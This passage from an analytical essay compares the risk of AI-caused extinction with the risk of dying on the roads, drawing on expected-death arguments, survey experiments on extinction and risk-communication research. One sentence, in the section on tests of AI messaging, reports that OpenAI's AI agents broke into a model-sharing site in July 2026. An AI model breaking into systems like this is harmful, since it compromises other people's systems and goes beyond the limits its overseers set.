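The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks much larger disasters deserve extra weight. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain deaths of 200 people. The expected deaths are equal, but he argues that losing about two-thirds of Americans would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. That seems right, because the survivors would lose most of their doctors, farmers and engineers, and many more people would die as a result. Those later deaths belong in the expected total, and an analyst who includes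 them needs to give the disaster itself less extra weight. The same reasoning applies to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

### Irreversibility and future people

Societies can learn from road deaths. Sandman describes how seat-belt laws, police checks and campaigns against drunk driving changed what drivers did, after many people had died. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so mistakes about AI that lead to it can only be corrected beforehand. This is a reason to treat extinction risk from AI differently from the risk of driving, even when expected deaths are equal.

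How often a risk is repeated also matters for any limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI model. If 35 models in turn each had a 2% chance of causing extinction, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51%.

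Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because humanity could recover from the first.

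*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his prediction with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers asked participants who ranked these in the expected order whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted participants who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants saw altered versions of the question.

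| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad (UK) | (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit's prediction was correct. Of the Oxford students who saw the original question, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 86% (24 out of 28) of people who said reducing existential risk was their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think first of the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless prompted. Results from the zebra and reminder versions support this, though the sterilisation result was not statistically significant in the American sample.

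The test is strict. Suppose a participant measures harm by the number of deaths, plus something for the lost future. The 80% catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and extinction kills only a further 20%. She therefore counts as finding extinction uniquely bad only if she thinks the lost future is worse than the deaths of 60% of humanity, or about 5 billion people. If she thought it was as bad as 4 billion deaths, she would not count, even though she cared a great deal about the future.

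The experiments measure what people think but can't settle whether they are right. If preventing a good life from existing is a loss, as Parfit and many others believe, then extinction is far worse than the deaths alone would make it. Under some other ethical theories, only harm to people alive at the time counts.

Whether future people count can decide a comparison with driving on its own. If only people alive today count, a 0.14% chance of extinction within ten years equals the world's road deaths over that period in expected deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, the break-even chance is 11.6 million road deaths ÷ 10¹⁶, or about one in a billion. Almost any estimate of AI risk would then outweigh driving. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but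 calls it "an impractical detour", because a threat to everyone alive is reason enough to act. A writer can count only living people and state that the comparison leaves out future people.

### The case for counting expected deaths

Expected deaths leave things out, but there is still a strong argument for using them. Suppose a government can afford one of two safety programmes. New crash barriers would save ten lives. Stronger dams would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flood that would kill 5,000 people, which saves five expected lives. A government that counts each disaster death three times would choose the dams, because 3 × 5 is more than 10. That choice would result in five more expected deaths than building the barriers.

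If the government makes many choices like this, it will almost certainly lose lives it could have saved at no extra cost. A citizen who doesn't know whether a crash or a flood is more likely to kill her has a better chance of surviving if the government counts every death equally, whether people die alone or together.

The measure also helps with numbers that people find hard to grasp. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, point out that people struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from a risk of 1 in 100,000, even though the second is a hundred times the first. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses their concern that officials may overreact to rare but striking dangers and do too little about voluntary ones. Calculating expected deaths is a way to check whether officials are making these mistakes.

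Most people don't set their priorities this way. Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues from most to least important. Reducing the risk of extinction had an average rank of 5.3, behind healthcare at 2.6 but ahead of reducing car crashes at 6.7. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median probability at which participants would make preventing extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But it hardly changed their choices between preventing extinction and issues such as education.

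A rule can be good even if people don't follow it. A more serious objection is that this rule gives strange results when an enormous harm has a tiny probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because similar arithmetic could justify almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any imaginable disaster. The objection is much weaker at 3% or 10%, since doctors and insurers deal with probabilities of that size every day.

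Expected deaths are therefore a good starting point for comparing AI with driving. The calculation can also include harms that follow the deaths, if someone can estimate them, but not consent or fairness, because these concern how people treat one another as well as how many die.

### Does accepting driving mean accepting AI?

People who say "you accept driving, so you should accept this" leave out most of their argument. Written out in full, it goes:

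1. You accept driving.
2. Driving gives you a yearly risk of death of about 108 micromorts.
3. AI gives you a yearly risk of death no greater than that.
4. Anyone who accepts one risk should accept any other risk that is no greater.
5. So you should accept the risk from AI.

The conclusion follows if the other four statements are true. The figure for driving is sound for an average American. The claim that AI is no more dangerous is true on the superforecasters' estimate if the risk is spread evenly over the century, but false on the AI experts' estimate.

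It is also unclear that people accept the risk of driving. Fischhoff argues that people choose courses of action, some of which carry risks, and don't accept or reject a risk in isolation. The same driver may take an extra risk to pass a slow car, and on another evening wait until well after the bars close before driving home. Using a car in spite of the danger doesn't mean being content with the danger. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, motor vehicles would have had to be roughly five to eight times safer for participants to call the risk acceptable. (The exact figures deserve little trust, since by the same measure skiing needed to be at least seven times safer and handguns hardly safer at all.)

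The weakest step is the rule that anyone who accepts one risk should accept any other that is no greater. Under this rule, a person who accepts driving would also have to accept each of a hundred more risks of the same size, which together would total about 10,800 micromorts a year, roughly equal to a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. The rule also leaves out what people get in return for taking a risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the standards that official and independent bodies used for acceptable risk and found no fixed level that was acceptable in every case. It said the judgement may also depend on whether the harm is reversible, whether people chose the risk, what they gain from it, and what the alternatives are.

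The opposite argument, that nobody should accept a 10% risk from AI because nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, has the same fault. It assumes that a person who refuses one risk should refuse every other risk as large. But a patient who will otherwise die may sensibly agree to an operation with a 10% chance of killing her.

Showing that the two risks are alike in more than size can repair either argument. But showing this takes most of the work needed to judge AI directly, after which the comparison with an everyday hazard adds little. The comparison with driving does refute the position that no technology may carry any risk of death, since nearly everyone who holds it also travels by car.

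## Presenting the comparison and what experiments found about audiences

An audience may reject a comparison even if its arithmetic is right. Communication consultants have long warned that people who worry about a factory or a reactor resent hearing that they run a bigger risk on the drive home. The best-known version is in the 1988 manual for chemical plant managers discussed earlier. Researchers have since tested the manual's advice several times, and the results mostly don't support it.

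### The manual's five ranks

In the manual *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) sorted comparisons into five ranks by how much each strains the audience's trust in the speaker. Their imaginary speaker manages a plant in the small town of Evanston. The plant emits ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, and he has to explain a risk of 0.007 extra cancers among 3,500 residents. The table gives one of the manual's examples for each rank. The AI examples in the last column are not from the manual.

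| Rank | Kind of comparison | Example for the plant | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at another time, against a standard, or as estimated by someone else | Emissions are half the legal limit | Two groups' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 |
| 2 | Acting and not acting, or the same risk elsewhere | The risk with and without new equipment | The risk with and without regulation |
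| 3 | One source of a harm and all sources of it | The plant's share of all cancers in the town | AI's share of all extinction risk |
| 4 | Risk and benefit, or another cause of the same harm | A yearly chest X-ray, with twice the cancer risk | Nuclear war as a cause of extinction |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | Being struck by lightning | Driving, smoking or flying |

In their manual, Covello and colleagues put comparisons with driving and smoking in the last rank because they thought a worried resident would probably hear that the plant's risk must be acceptable because it is smaller, and that anyone who drives or smokes has lost the right to object to it. Both are claims about acceptability, and she would be right to reject them. Such comparisons also ignore differences that matter to her, such as whether she chose the risk. They were even more wary of comparisons with peanut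 butter. They expected a manager to seem patronising if he told a room of mothers that his chemical was safer than their children's sandwiches.

They did not rule out these comparisons entirely, but they advised any manager who insisted on using one to begin by admitting that he was comparing "apples and oranges" and only wanted to show the size of the risk. This caveat became important when researchers tried to explain the first test of the ranking.

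The manual also contains a mistake about units. It introduces the 0.007 cancers as a yearly figure, but several sample statements treat it as the total over 70 years. A manager who read out both would have given his neighbours two risks that differ by a factor of 70.

The ranking was based on the authors' experience. In a note he later added to the online copy, Sandman described some of its conclusions as "seat-of-the-pants" and conceded that research had not supported all of them, though he stood by the advice about the worst comparisons. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) agreed that comparisons with familiar risks are unpopular, but he based this on the "anecdotal experience" of people who had tried them. He also criticised a belief common among people who make such comparisons, that anyone who refuses a small risk must want no risk at all, and found little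 systematic evidence for it.

### The first test and the asbestos trial

Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups of people how acceptable they found 14 of the manual's sample statements. Participants imagined advising the plant manager before he spoke to a concerned but calm community. If the ranking were right, they should have preferred statements from the higher ranks, but the study found no correlation between the ranking and their judgements. Participants even rated the comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well.

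Slovic and Covello, who co-wrote the manual, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They accepted that critics of unrelated comparisons might have been wrong, but advised against reviving such comparisons yet. The scenario was calm, and they expected an angry or distrustful community to react worse. They also noted that the statement about unrelated risks included the manual's caveat, so it made no claim about whether the risk was acceptable. Most speakers who compare a factory with driving do suggest that the factory's risk is acceptable.

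They described their own experiment to show what can happen when a speaker does claim that a risk is acceptable. They recruited 117 people through a newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in a trial. A company had supplied asbestos insulation to a school, and the jurors had to decide whether the company had exposed pupils and staff to an unreasonable risk of disease. All of them learned that attending the school for three years added 0.23 deaths per million pupils over a lifetime. This is 0.23 micromorts, which is less than the average American's daily risk of dying on the roads.

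Some jurors also saw a table of lifetime risks per million people. Smoking a pack a day for 20 years was at the top with 88,000 deaths, followed by a daily diet drink containing saccharin (170), chest X-rays (41), peanut butter (11) and living in a brick house (4). The asbestos was at the bottom. An expert for the company explained the table and said he would not be concerned about sending his own family to the school.

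Another group read all of this and then a reply from the school's expert. She argued that exposure could be much higher than average during repairs, and that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one. She also pointed out that the children had not chosen the risk and that safer materials might do the same job.

| What the jurors saw | Number of jurors | Mean risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
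|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure, the table and the company's expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of these and the reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison lowered both the risk ratings and the share of guilty verdicts, but the short reply criticizing it removed the whole effect. Slovic and colleagues found this remarkable because the table made the asbestos risk look minuscule.

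Jurors who had first judged the case on the asbestos figure alone then saw the table and answered again. Their mean risk rating fell from 3.53 to 2.13, with 21 of the 30 lowering their rating and none raising it. But only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. They seem to have accepted that the risk was small but not that it was acceptable, and still blamed the company for it.

The experiment was small, and a 30% guilty rate among 27 people means only about eight jurors voted guilty. The results also can't show which of the school's objections persuaded people. Slovic and colleagues urged caution because the trial was artificial and the arguments were brief.

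### Johnson's replications

Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the trial with the same materials and questions. The comparison again lowered people's estimates of the risk and the reply raised them, but both effects were much weaker. Most judgements did not change. Jurors' backgrounds and general beliefs, such as how likely they thought any exposure to a carcinogen was to cause cancer, mattered more.

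Johnson also tried a version in which the company's expert dismissed the likely criticisms of his comparison in advance. Jurors who heard this were less likely to change their views after reading the reply. Psychologists call this "inoculation", because a weak dose of the opposing argument seems to protect people against the full one. It may work just as well for a misleading comparison as for a fair one, so an audience's resistance to criticism doesn't show that the comparison is sound.

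Critics of Roth's study, and Roth's own team, had suggested that people might prefer the comparisons in the manual's higher ranks if the risk was local, the town was angry and nobody knew the manager. Johnson (2003) tested this in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, giving more than 200 New Jersey residents either the original calm scenario or one with these features. Their preferences did not match the ranking in either case, even among participants who lived near industry or often worried about pollution. More than half of the ratings were positive, and preferences varied so widely that no single ranking could have suited everyone.

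Every study so far has asked people to imagine living in an angry town, so the manual's prediction remains untested among people who do. A manager facing real neighbours has good reason to be careful, but Sandman's view that the advice on the worst comparisons has held up goes further than the experiments support.

### Incinerators and vaccines

The best evidence for the manual's warning comes from a study of support for a hazardous waste incinerator. Freudenburg and Rursch (1994), in *The Risks of “Putting the Numbers in Context”*, gave people either a simple statistical summary of the incinerator's risks or a comparison with the risks of smoking, and asked how they would vote in a local referendum. The statistics modestly increased support for the incinerator, while the comparison slightly reduced it. The difference between the two messages was statistically significant, so the comparison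 was less persuasive than the statistics, but this does not show that the slight fall in support was more than chance.

The largest trial of a road-death comparison found the opposite. Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, told 8,998 people in the United States and Britain about a hypothetical vaccine and its risk of serious blood clots. Some participants also saw the motor vehicle death rate, which was 12 per 100,000 Americans in 2020. Others saw the COVID-19 death rate or no comparison. The researchers separately varied whether the words "very low risk" appeared beside the figure for clots.

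Without a comparison, 65% of participants were willing to take the vaccine. The road comparison raised this by 2.4 percentage points. The evidence for this small effect is weak, since the 95% confidence interval ran from almost zero to 4.7 points. The words "very low risk" raised willingness by 3.0 points, and willingness was 6.1 points higher among participants who saw both the words and the road comparison than among those who saw neither.

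The comparison with COVID-19 deaths raised willingness by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The manual's ranking would have predicted the reverse, because the disease is the risk people run by refusing the vaccine, while road deaths have nothing to do with it. Sudharsanan and colleagues were surprised too, and suggested that people may find it easier to judge a new risk against one they have known for years. (The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the road comparison may not really be better.)

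These messages were loose by the standards of a careful risk comparison. The trial's protocol, *The effect of framing and communicating COVID-19 vaccine side-effect risks*, gives the risks as 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people who "may develop serious blood clots" and 170 in 100,000 unvaccinated Americans who had died of COVID-19 in a year. This compares blood clots, which some people survive, with deaths, and a single vaccination with a year of exposure. The comparison still favours the vaccine, but participants could have responded to it without understanding what either number measured.

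Comparison with a single everyday risk may also not help people enough. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when given the probability of a serious accident and comparisons with risks such as car accidents. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, including comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale. On this evidence, a speaker should compare the risk in question with at least one smaller and one larger risk.

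### How far the results apply to AI

An unchallenged comparison can lower people's estimate of a risk, and a rebuttal can raise it again. Both effects were large in one small study and modest in later ones. The experiments don't show that comparisons with driving or smoking generally backfire. But Freudenburg and Rursch's incinerator study is a reason to test a message before relying on it.

Nearly all of these experiments concern a speaker who wants to reassure people about a small risk, so they are most relevant to someone who compares AI with driving to calm an audience. Such a speaker should expect the comparison to have some effect until an opponent points out that people choose to drive and benefit from it.

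Many AI comparisons are meant to alarm, and they usually involve much larger probabilities. An extinction estimate of 3% is about 130,000 times the asbestos risk in the mock trial. An audience that would distrust a company's reassurance might trust a warning, or might suspect the speaker of exaggerating. The tests described above don't show which reaction to expect.

### Tests of messages about AI

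Researchers have tested several kinds of warning about AI since 2024, but apparently none that compared AI risk with driving, smoking or flying. The closest is an experiment in the 2022 tournament that gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. It also changed the format of the answer, so it is unclear how much the examples lowered people's estimates. The result still suggests that mentioning such rare events may make an audience less alarmed.

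Tests of other messages give some indirect evidence. AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 500 people, and its post *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports how much each argument changed their estimates. The argument from expert opinion did worst. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written digest, reports that estimates rose by an average of only 1.3% when the arguments appeared alone, and that participants who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. If those figures are right, a reply can weaken a warning about AI much as it weakened the reassurance about asbestos.

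Appeals to authority also did poorly in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Engagious, a message-testing firm, plays scripts to people while they turn a dial to show their reaction. Its first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a site where developers share models. Engagious reports that this script had a sizable persuasive effect. The full extent of the incident became public in the weeks between the two rounds, so news coverage may explain some of the difference.

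These results matter for comparisons with everyday hazards because a p(doom) is an expert's opinion. The claim that AI is 97 times as dangerous as driving depends on that opinion, even though it may look like a statistic, so anyone who distrusts the expert has no reason to believe the ratio.

A longer explanation may change beliefs more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development goes unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The rise was smallest among people who already knew the subject well. There was no control group, and attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, so the talk may have changed their beliefs by less than 20 percentage points.

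A higher estimate does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children mobilised the audience most. One barrier they describe is that people have nothing in their own lives to relate extinction to. A comparison with driving would give them something, so it is worth testing, but whether it would help is a guess.

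Critics sometimes fear that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in the United States and Britain. More than 10,000 people took part, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants stayed concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. An alarming comparison may have other faults, but this evidence does not support the claim that such warnings distract people.

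### Why a large extinction figure may not move people

Sandman thinks statistics alone rarely change how people feel about a risk. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, his response to a magazine's claim that extinction is more likely than death in a car crash, he gives five reasons why such a figure might leave people unmoved. These reasons are his judgement as a consultant with more than 40 years' experience, and he did not test them on this subject.

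His first reason is denial. People who find a fear unbearable may stop thinking about its cause, as some women who are terrified of breast cancer avoid checking for lumps. More frightening numbers would then make the denial worse. His second reason is futility, the belief that nothing can be done.

People also feel less responsible for preventing extinction than for driving safely. A driver who causes a crash knows it is her fault, but no one person is responsible for preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war, and people have their own work to do.

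Another problem is that people tend to round the probability of extremely unlikely events down to zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* provides some evidence of this from another field, describing laboratory experiments in which many participants offered nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. Sandman adds that someone who announces the end of the world reminds most people of a man in a dirty robe with a hand-drawn sign.

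His last reason is that people may dislike the precautions more than the danger. During the Cold War, some Americans agreed that the arms race could end in catastrophe but feared Soviet domination more. Similarly, people who look forward to what AI could do for them have a motive to believe it is safe.

These explanations call for different responses. A speaker who thinks the audience is rounding the risk down to zero would want to make it vivid, but doing so could push an audience in denial further into denial. Both audiences may look equally calm, so a speaker can't use Sandman's account to choose a response without some way of finding out why people are calm.

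He also describes a "seesaw". People who are torn between how terrible a risk is and how unlikely it is tend to focus on whichever half the speaker neglects. He suggests that a speaker who wants to worry them more should stress how unlikely the event is, so that they think about how awful it would still be. This tactic is hard to reconcile with a comparison meant to inform people. An honest speaker should give both the probability and the outcome, whatever the effect on the audience.

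*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* suggests that fear can also make people less sensitive to even large differences in how likely an outcome is. If so, a frightened audience might react much the same way to a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 as to a 3% chance, although only the 3% chance would make AI more dangerous than driving.

### Rewriting a bad comparison

Suppose a campaigner who wants to ban advanced AI prints this in a leaflet:

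> Experts say there is a 25% chance that AI will destroy us. Your odds of dying in a car crash are only 1 in 93. AI is 23 times more dangerous than driving, so if you wear a seat belt, you should support a ban.

The division is correct, but almost everything else needs to change. A defensible version could read:

> In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) put it at 0.38%. At the 2025 death rate, an average American's chance of dying on the roads over the same 78 years would be about 0.84%. Smoking kills about 50% of lifelong smokers. AI is therefore more dangerous than driving by the experts' estimate, but less dangerous by the superforecasters'. The road figure comes from counted deaths, while the AI figures are judgements that nobody can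 check. We want a ban on advanced AI, but this comparison only shows how large the risk might be. Whether to accept that risk also depends on what people stand to gain from AI and who gets to decide.

The 25% figure had to be removed because it was Amodei's estimate for an outcome that need not involve any deaths. The leaflet had also attributed it to "experts", when it came from one person. The new figures are for extinction, so they can be compared with road deaths, and they come from two identified groups.

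The probabilities now cover the same period. Before, the odds of 1 in 93 covered a lifetime and Amodei's estimate had no date, so their ratio had no clear meaning. The probabilities are also all percentages now. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports British experiments in which people tended to see the same risk of death as higher when it was given as a frequency, such as 10 out of 1,000, than as a percentage. A leaflet that mixes the two formats can therefore make one hazard look larger without changing its probability.

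Two AI estimates replace one because the ranking depends on which is right. A campaigner may not want to print the lower figure, but leaving it out would hide the main disagreement. Smoking gives readers a larger risk to set beside driving, in line with Kunreuther and colleagues' advice. It also answers one of the nine questions in Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, which asks whether the speaker has included any risk smaller than the one under discussion. For a campaigner trying to alarm people, the equivalent test is whether she has included a larger one. (The 50% comes from Richard Doll and Richard Peto's long-running study of British doctors. The 1 in 4 given earlier is too low for people who smoke all their lives.)

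The seat-belt argument was an acceptability claim. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, but a ban on advanced AI would sacrifice large benefits if the technology turned out to be safe and useful. In the new version, the campaigner admits that the comparison can't settle whether the risk is acceptable, and openly states what they want. Sandman recommends both, since readers who discover a speaker's motive for themselves may also distrust the numbers.

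Admitting the comparison's limits may also leave an opponent less to attack. The school's expert in the asbestos trial mainly objected that one accepted risk does not justify another, and the rewritten leaflet already includes that concession. Johnson's inoculation result only partly supports this, because the expert in his experiment dismissed the criticisms instead of accepting them.

The rewritten version is over three times as long and much less striking, so it may persuade fewer people. If the campaigner has room for only one sentence, she could write that AI's chance of causing extinction by 2100 is about half an average American's chance of dying on the roads over the same period if superforecasters are right, and about three and a half times that chance if AI experts are right.

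## Judging claims that AI is more dangerous than driving or flying

The campaigner's leaflet is fictional, but published comparisons have the same faults. In the best-known example, the arithmetic was right, but the figure for the catastrophe was not an estimate.

### The 2016 extinction claim

In spring 2016, two Oxford research groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report on dangers that could kill at least a tenth of humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. In a full-page quotation, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote that if humanity had a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year, a typical person would be over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. They took the 0.1% estimate from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics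 of climate change.

A yearly risk of 0.1% is 1,000 micromorts. An American's yearly chance of dying in a crash was then 1 in 9,395, or 106 micromorts, so the ratio is 9.4. The worldwide risk of dying on the road, about 150 micromorts per person, gives a ratio of nearly seven. The claim of "more than five times" was therefore cautious. Sandman points out in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* that it was also cautious because the 0.1% was for the death of everyone, and a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity must be at least as likely.

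A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), which is the figure journalists preferred. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, compared it with an American's lifetime odds of dying in a crash, 1 in 120, which he wrongly converted to 1.2% instead of 0.83%. The two figures also cover different periods, since few people live for a century. Over a 79-year life, the same yearly risk adds up to 7.6%, still about nine times the risk of dying in a crash.

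The problem was the 0.1% figure, which the economist Nicholas Stern had assumed when deciding how much a harm in 2106 should count compared with the same harm in 2006. He saw no reason to care less about people because they are born later, so he discounted future harms only for the chance that humanity would die out first, which he set at 0.1% a year. On that assumption, welfare a century away counts for 90.5% as much as welfare today. At 1% a year, it would count for only 37%.

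Newspapers reported the missing 9.5% in Stern's model as humanity's chance of dying out within a century. He needed a number that was small but not zero, and his argument didn't depend on its accuracy. If anything, he had a reason to err upwards to avoid overstating his case for cutting emissions, because a higher figure gave less weight to future generations.

Sandman describes how the assumption turned into an estimate. The report's text said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was true but misleading. The full-page quotation repeated "suggested" in its first sentence but called the number an "estimate" in its second. Robinson Meyer then based an article in *The Atlantic* on that quotation on 29 April 2016. A blog repost of the article, *the most important report ever human* (2016), preserves the uncorrected wording that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk.

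A critic on the blogging site Tumblr soon traced the number to Stern's model. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) quotes the critic's conclusion that the institute "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". The Global Priorities Project published an erratum that accepted the main point and linked to the critique. According to Sandman, the two sides agreed on what had happened and disagreed only about whether it was an honest mistake. *The Atlantic* changed its article and admitted in a note that it had presented a modelling assumption as a scholarly estimate. The note gave the assumption as .01 a year, which is ten times too high.

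Other modelling assumptions have been reported as predictions. Sandman recalls that in 2004 a CDC health economist ran assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic through a computer program, which produced a range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News reports called this range the CDC's prediction for bird flu.

Sandman thinks the mistake hardly affects the report's main point, that people take precautions against unlikely car crashes and could do the same for unlikely catastrophes. That argument still holds, but the ratio has no basis without Stern's 0.1% to compare with road deaths. Even a correct figure would not have shown that AI is more dangerous than driving, because it covered extinction from every cause.

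### Which of Mehta's objections hold

Salil Mehta, a statistician who had led the analytics team for the US Treasury's bank-rescue programme, raised five other objections to the claim in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article*. None of them concerns where the 0.1% came from.

He is right that nobody should compare a century of extinction risk with the risk to people alive now, who in the United States have about 43 years left on average. The 9.5% figure is too high for them, but the ratio holds because a shorter period reduces both risks. Over 43 years, the risk is 4.2% for extinction and 0.46% for car crashes, so the extinction risk is still about nine times as high.

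His next objection is that neither risk is the same every year. Road deaths do fall more heavily on the young, which affects lost years of life but not a yearly average over the whole population. His treatment of extinction is wrong. He argues that an event that happens once in several centuries must have a low probability at first and a higher one later, so he cuts the yearly risk to a third. But if such events are random, the risk is the same every year, however rare they are. He then takes off a third of the remainder because people live for less than a century, which confuses yearly risk with lifetime risk. These two steps reduce his estimate from 0.1% to 0.02%.

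Mehta also complains that the report added a new cause of death without reducing the others. This is the problem of competing causes again, and at 0.1% a year the correction is tiny. His fourth complaint, about rounding, can matter much more. A measured risk rounded to 0.1% a year could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, or from 4.9% to 13.9% over a century. But Stern hadn't measured the risk, so there was no more exact figure behind the rounded one. Mehta's last objection, that the report dwells on unlikely scenarios such as 6°C of warming, doesn't affect the car-crash claim, because Stern did not derive his 0.1% from any scenario.

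The history that Mehta cites gives the claim some support. He counts two events in the past 2,000 years that killed at least 15% of humanity. That is one per thousand years, or 0.1% a year, the same as Stern's number. If each killed exactly 15%, the average person's risk was 0.15 × 0.1%, or 150 micromorts a year, somewhat more than an American's risk of dying on the road. Using 10%, the report's actual threshold, would make the two risks about equal. A defensible version of the 2016 claim could have started from this history. But both events were pandemics, and medieval plagues are a poor guide to pandemic risk under modern medicine and can't be used to estimate the risk from AI.

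### Leigh's fifteen times

The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh made a similar claim in a book first published in 2021. According to the publisher's description of Leigh (2024), *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, a typical American has a 1 in 6 chance of dying in a catastrophe, such as nuclear war or out-of-control AI, which is fifteen times the risk of dying in a car crash. Leigh is more careful in an article of the same name, where he writes that if there is a one in six chance that humanity "could be wiped out" in the coming century, the typical Australian is fifteen times more likely to die that way than in a car crash.

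The 1 in 6 figure appears to come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives it as the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes that people survive, but Leigh treats the whole 1 in 6 as a chance of death in both versions of the claim.

The calculation also compares risks over different periods. Dividing 1 in 6 by the lifetime crash odds of 1 in 93 gives 15.5, which is presumably where the fifteen comes from. But the 1 in 6 covers a century, while the crash odds cover about 79 years. At a constant yearly risk, 1 in 6 over a century is 13.4% over 79 years, which lowers the ratio to about 12. If only half of that probability is for outcomes that kill everyone, the ratio for those outcomes is about six.

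So the multiple is too high, but the ranking is fairly robust if Ord's estimate is right. Catastrophe would still be more dangerous than driving if the risk of death made up more than about 8% of the total risk. For AI alone, where Ord put the risk at 1 in 10 over the century, the threshold is about 13%. But Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgement, and the superforecasters' much lower estimate reverses the ranking.

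A multiple of fifteen also can't be right for both the United States and Australia, because Australians die on the roads at less than half the American rate. If fifteen is right for an American, the multiple for an Australian should be over thirty.

Comparing an undated p(doom) with driving also causes problems when the estimate is low. One blogger who thinks there is only a 1 or 2% chance that AI kills everyone still tells his readers that they are much more likely to die from AI than in a car accident. An American's lifetime odds of dying in a crash are about 1.1%, so his estimate puts the risk from AI somewhere between roughly equal to that and not quite double it.

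### A 23-year-old's chance of dying from AI

In 2022 a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain calculated what was most likely to kill him in the next 30 years. He wanted to show that people can worry about AI for the sake of those alive today, whatever they think about future generations. He put his chance of dying from AI at 3.7% and from "natural causes" at 5.3%. If he did die in that time, the probability that AI was the cause would be 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%.

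The 3.7% combines two forecasts. He took the chance that someone builds AGI in each year from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He took the chance of catastrophe after that from Carlsmith's six steps, leaving out the first, which is that the technology becomes feasible. Multiplying the probabilities of the other five gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 7.9%. Since 3.7% is 47% of 7.9%, he must have put the chance of AGI by 2052 at about 47%.

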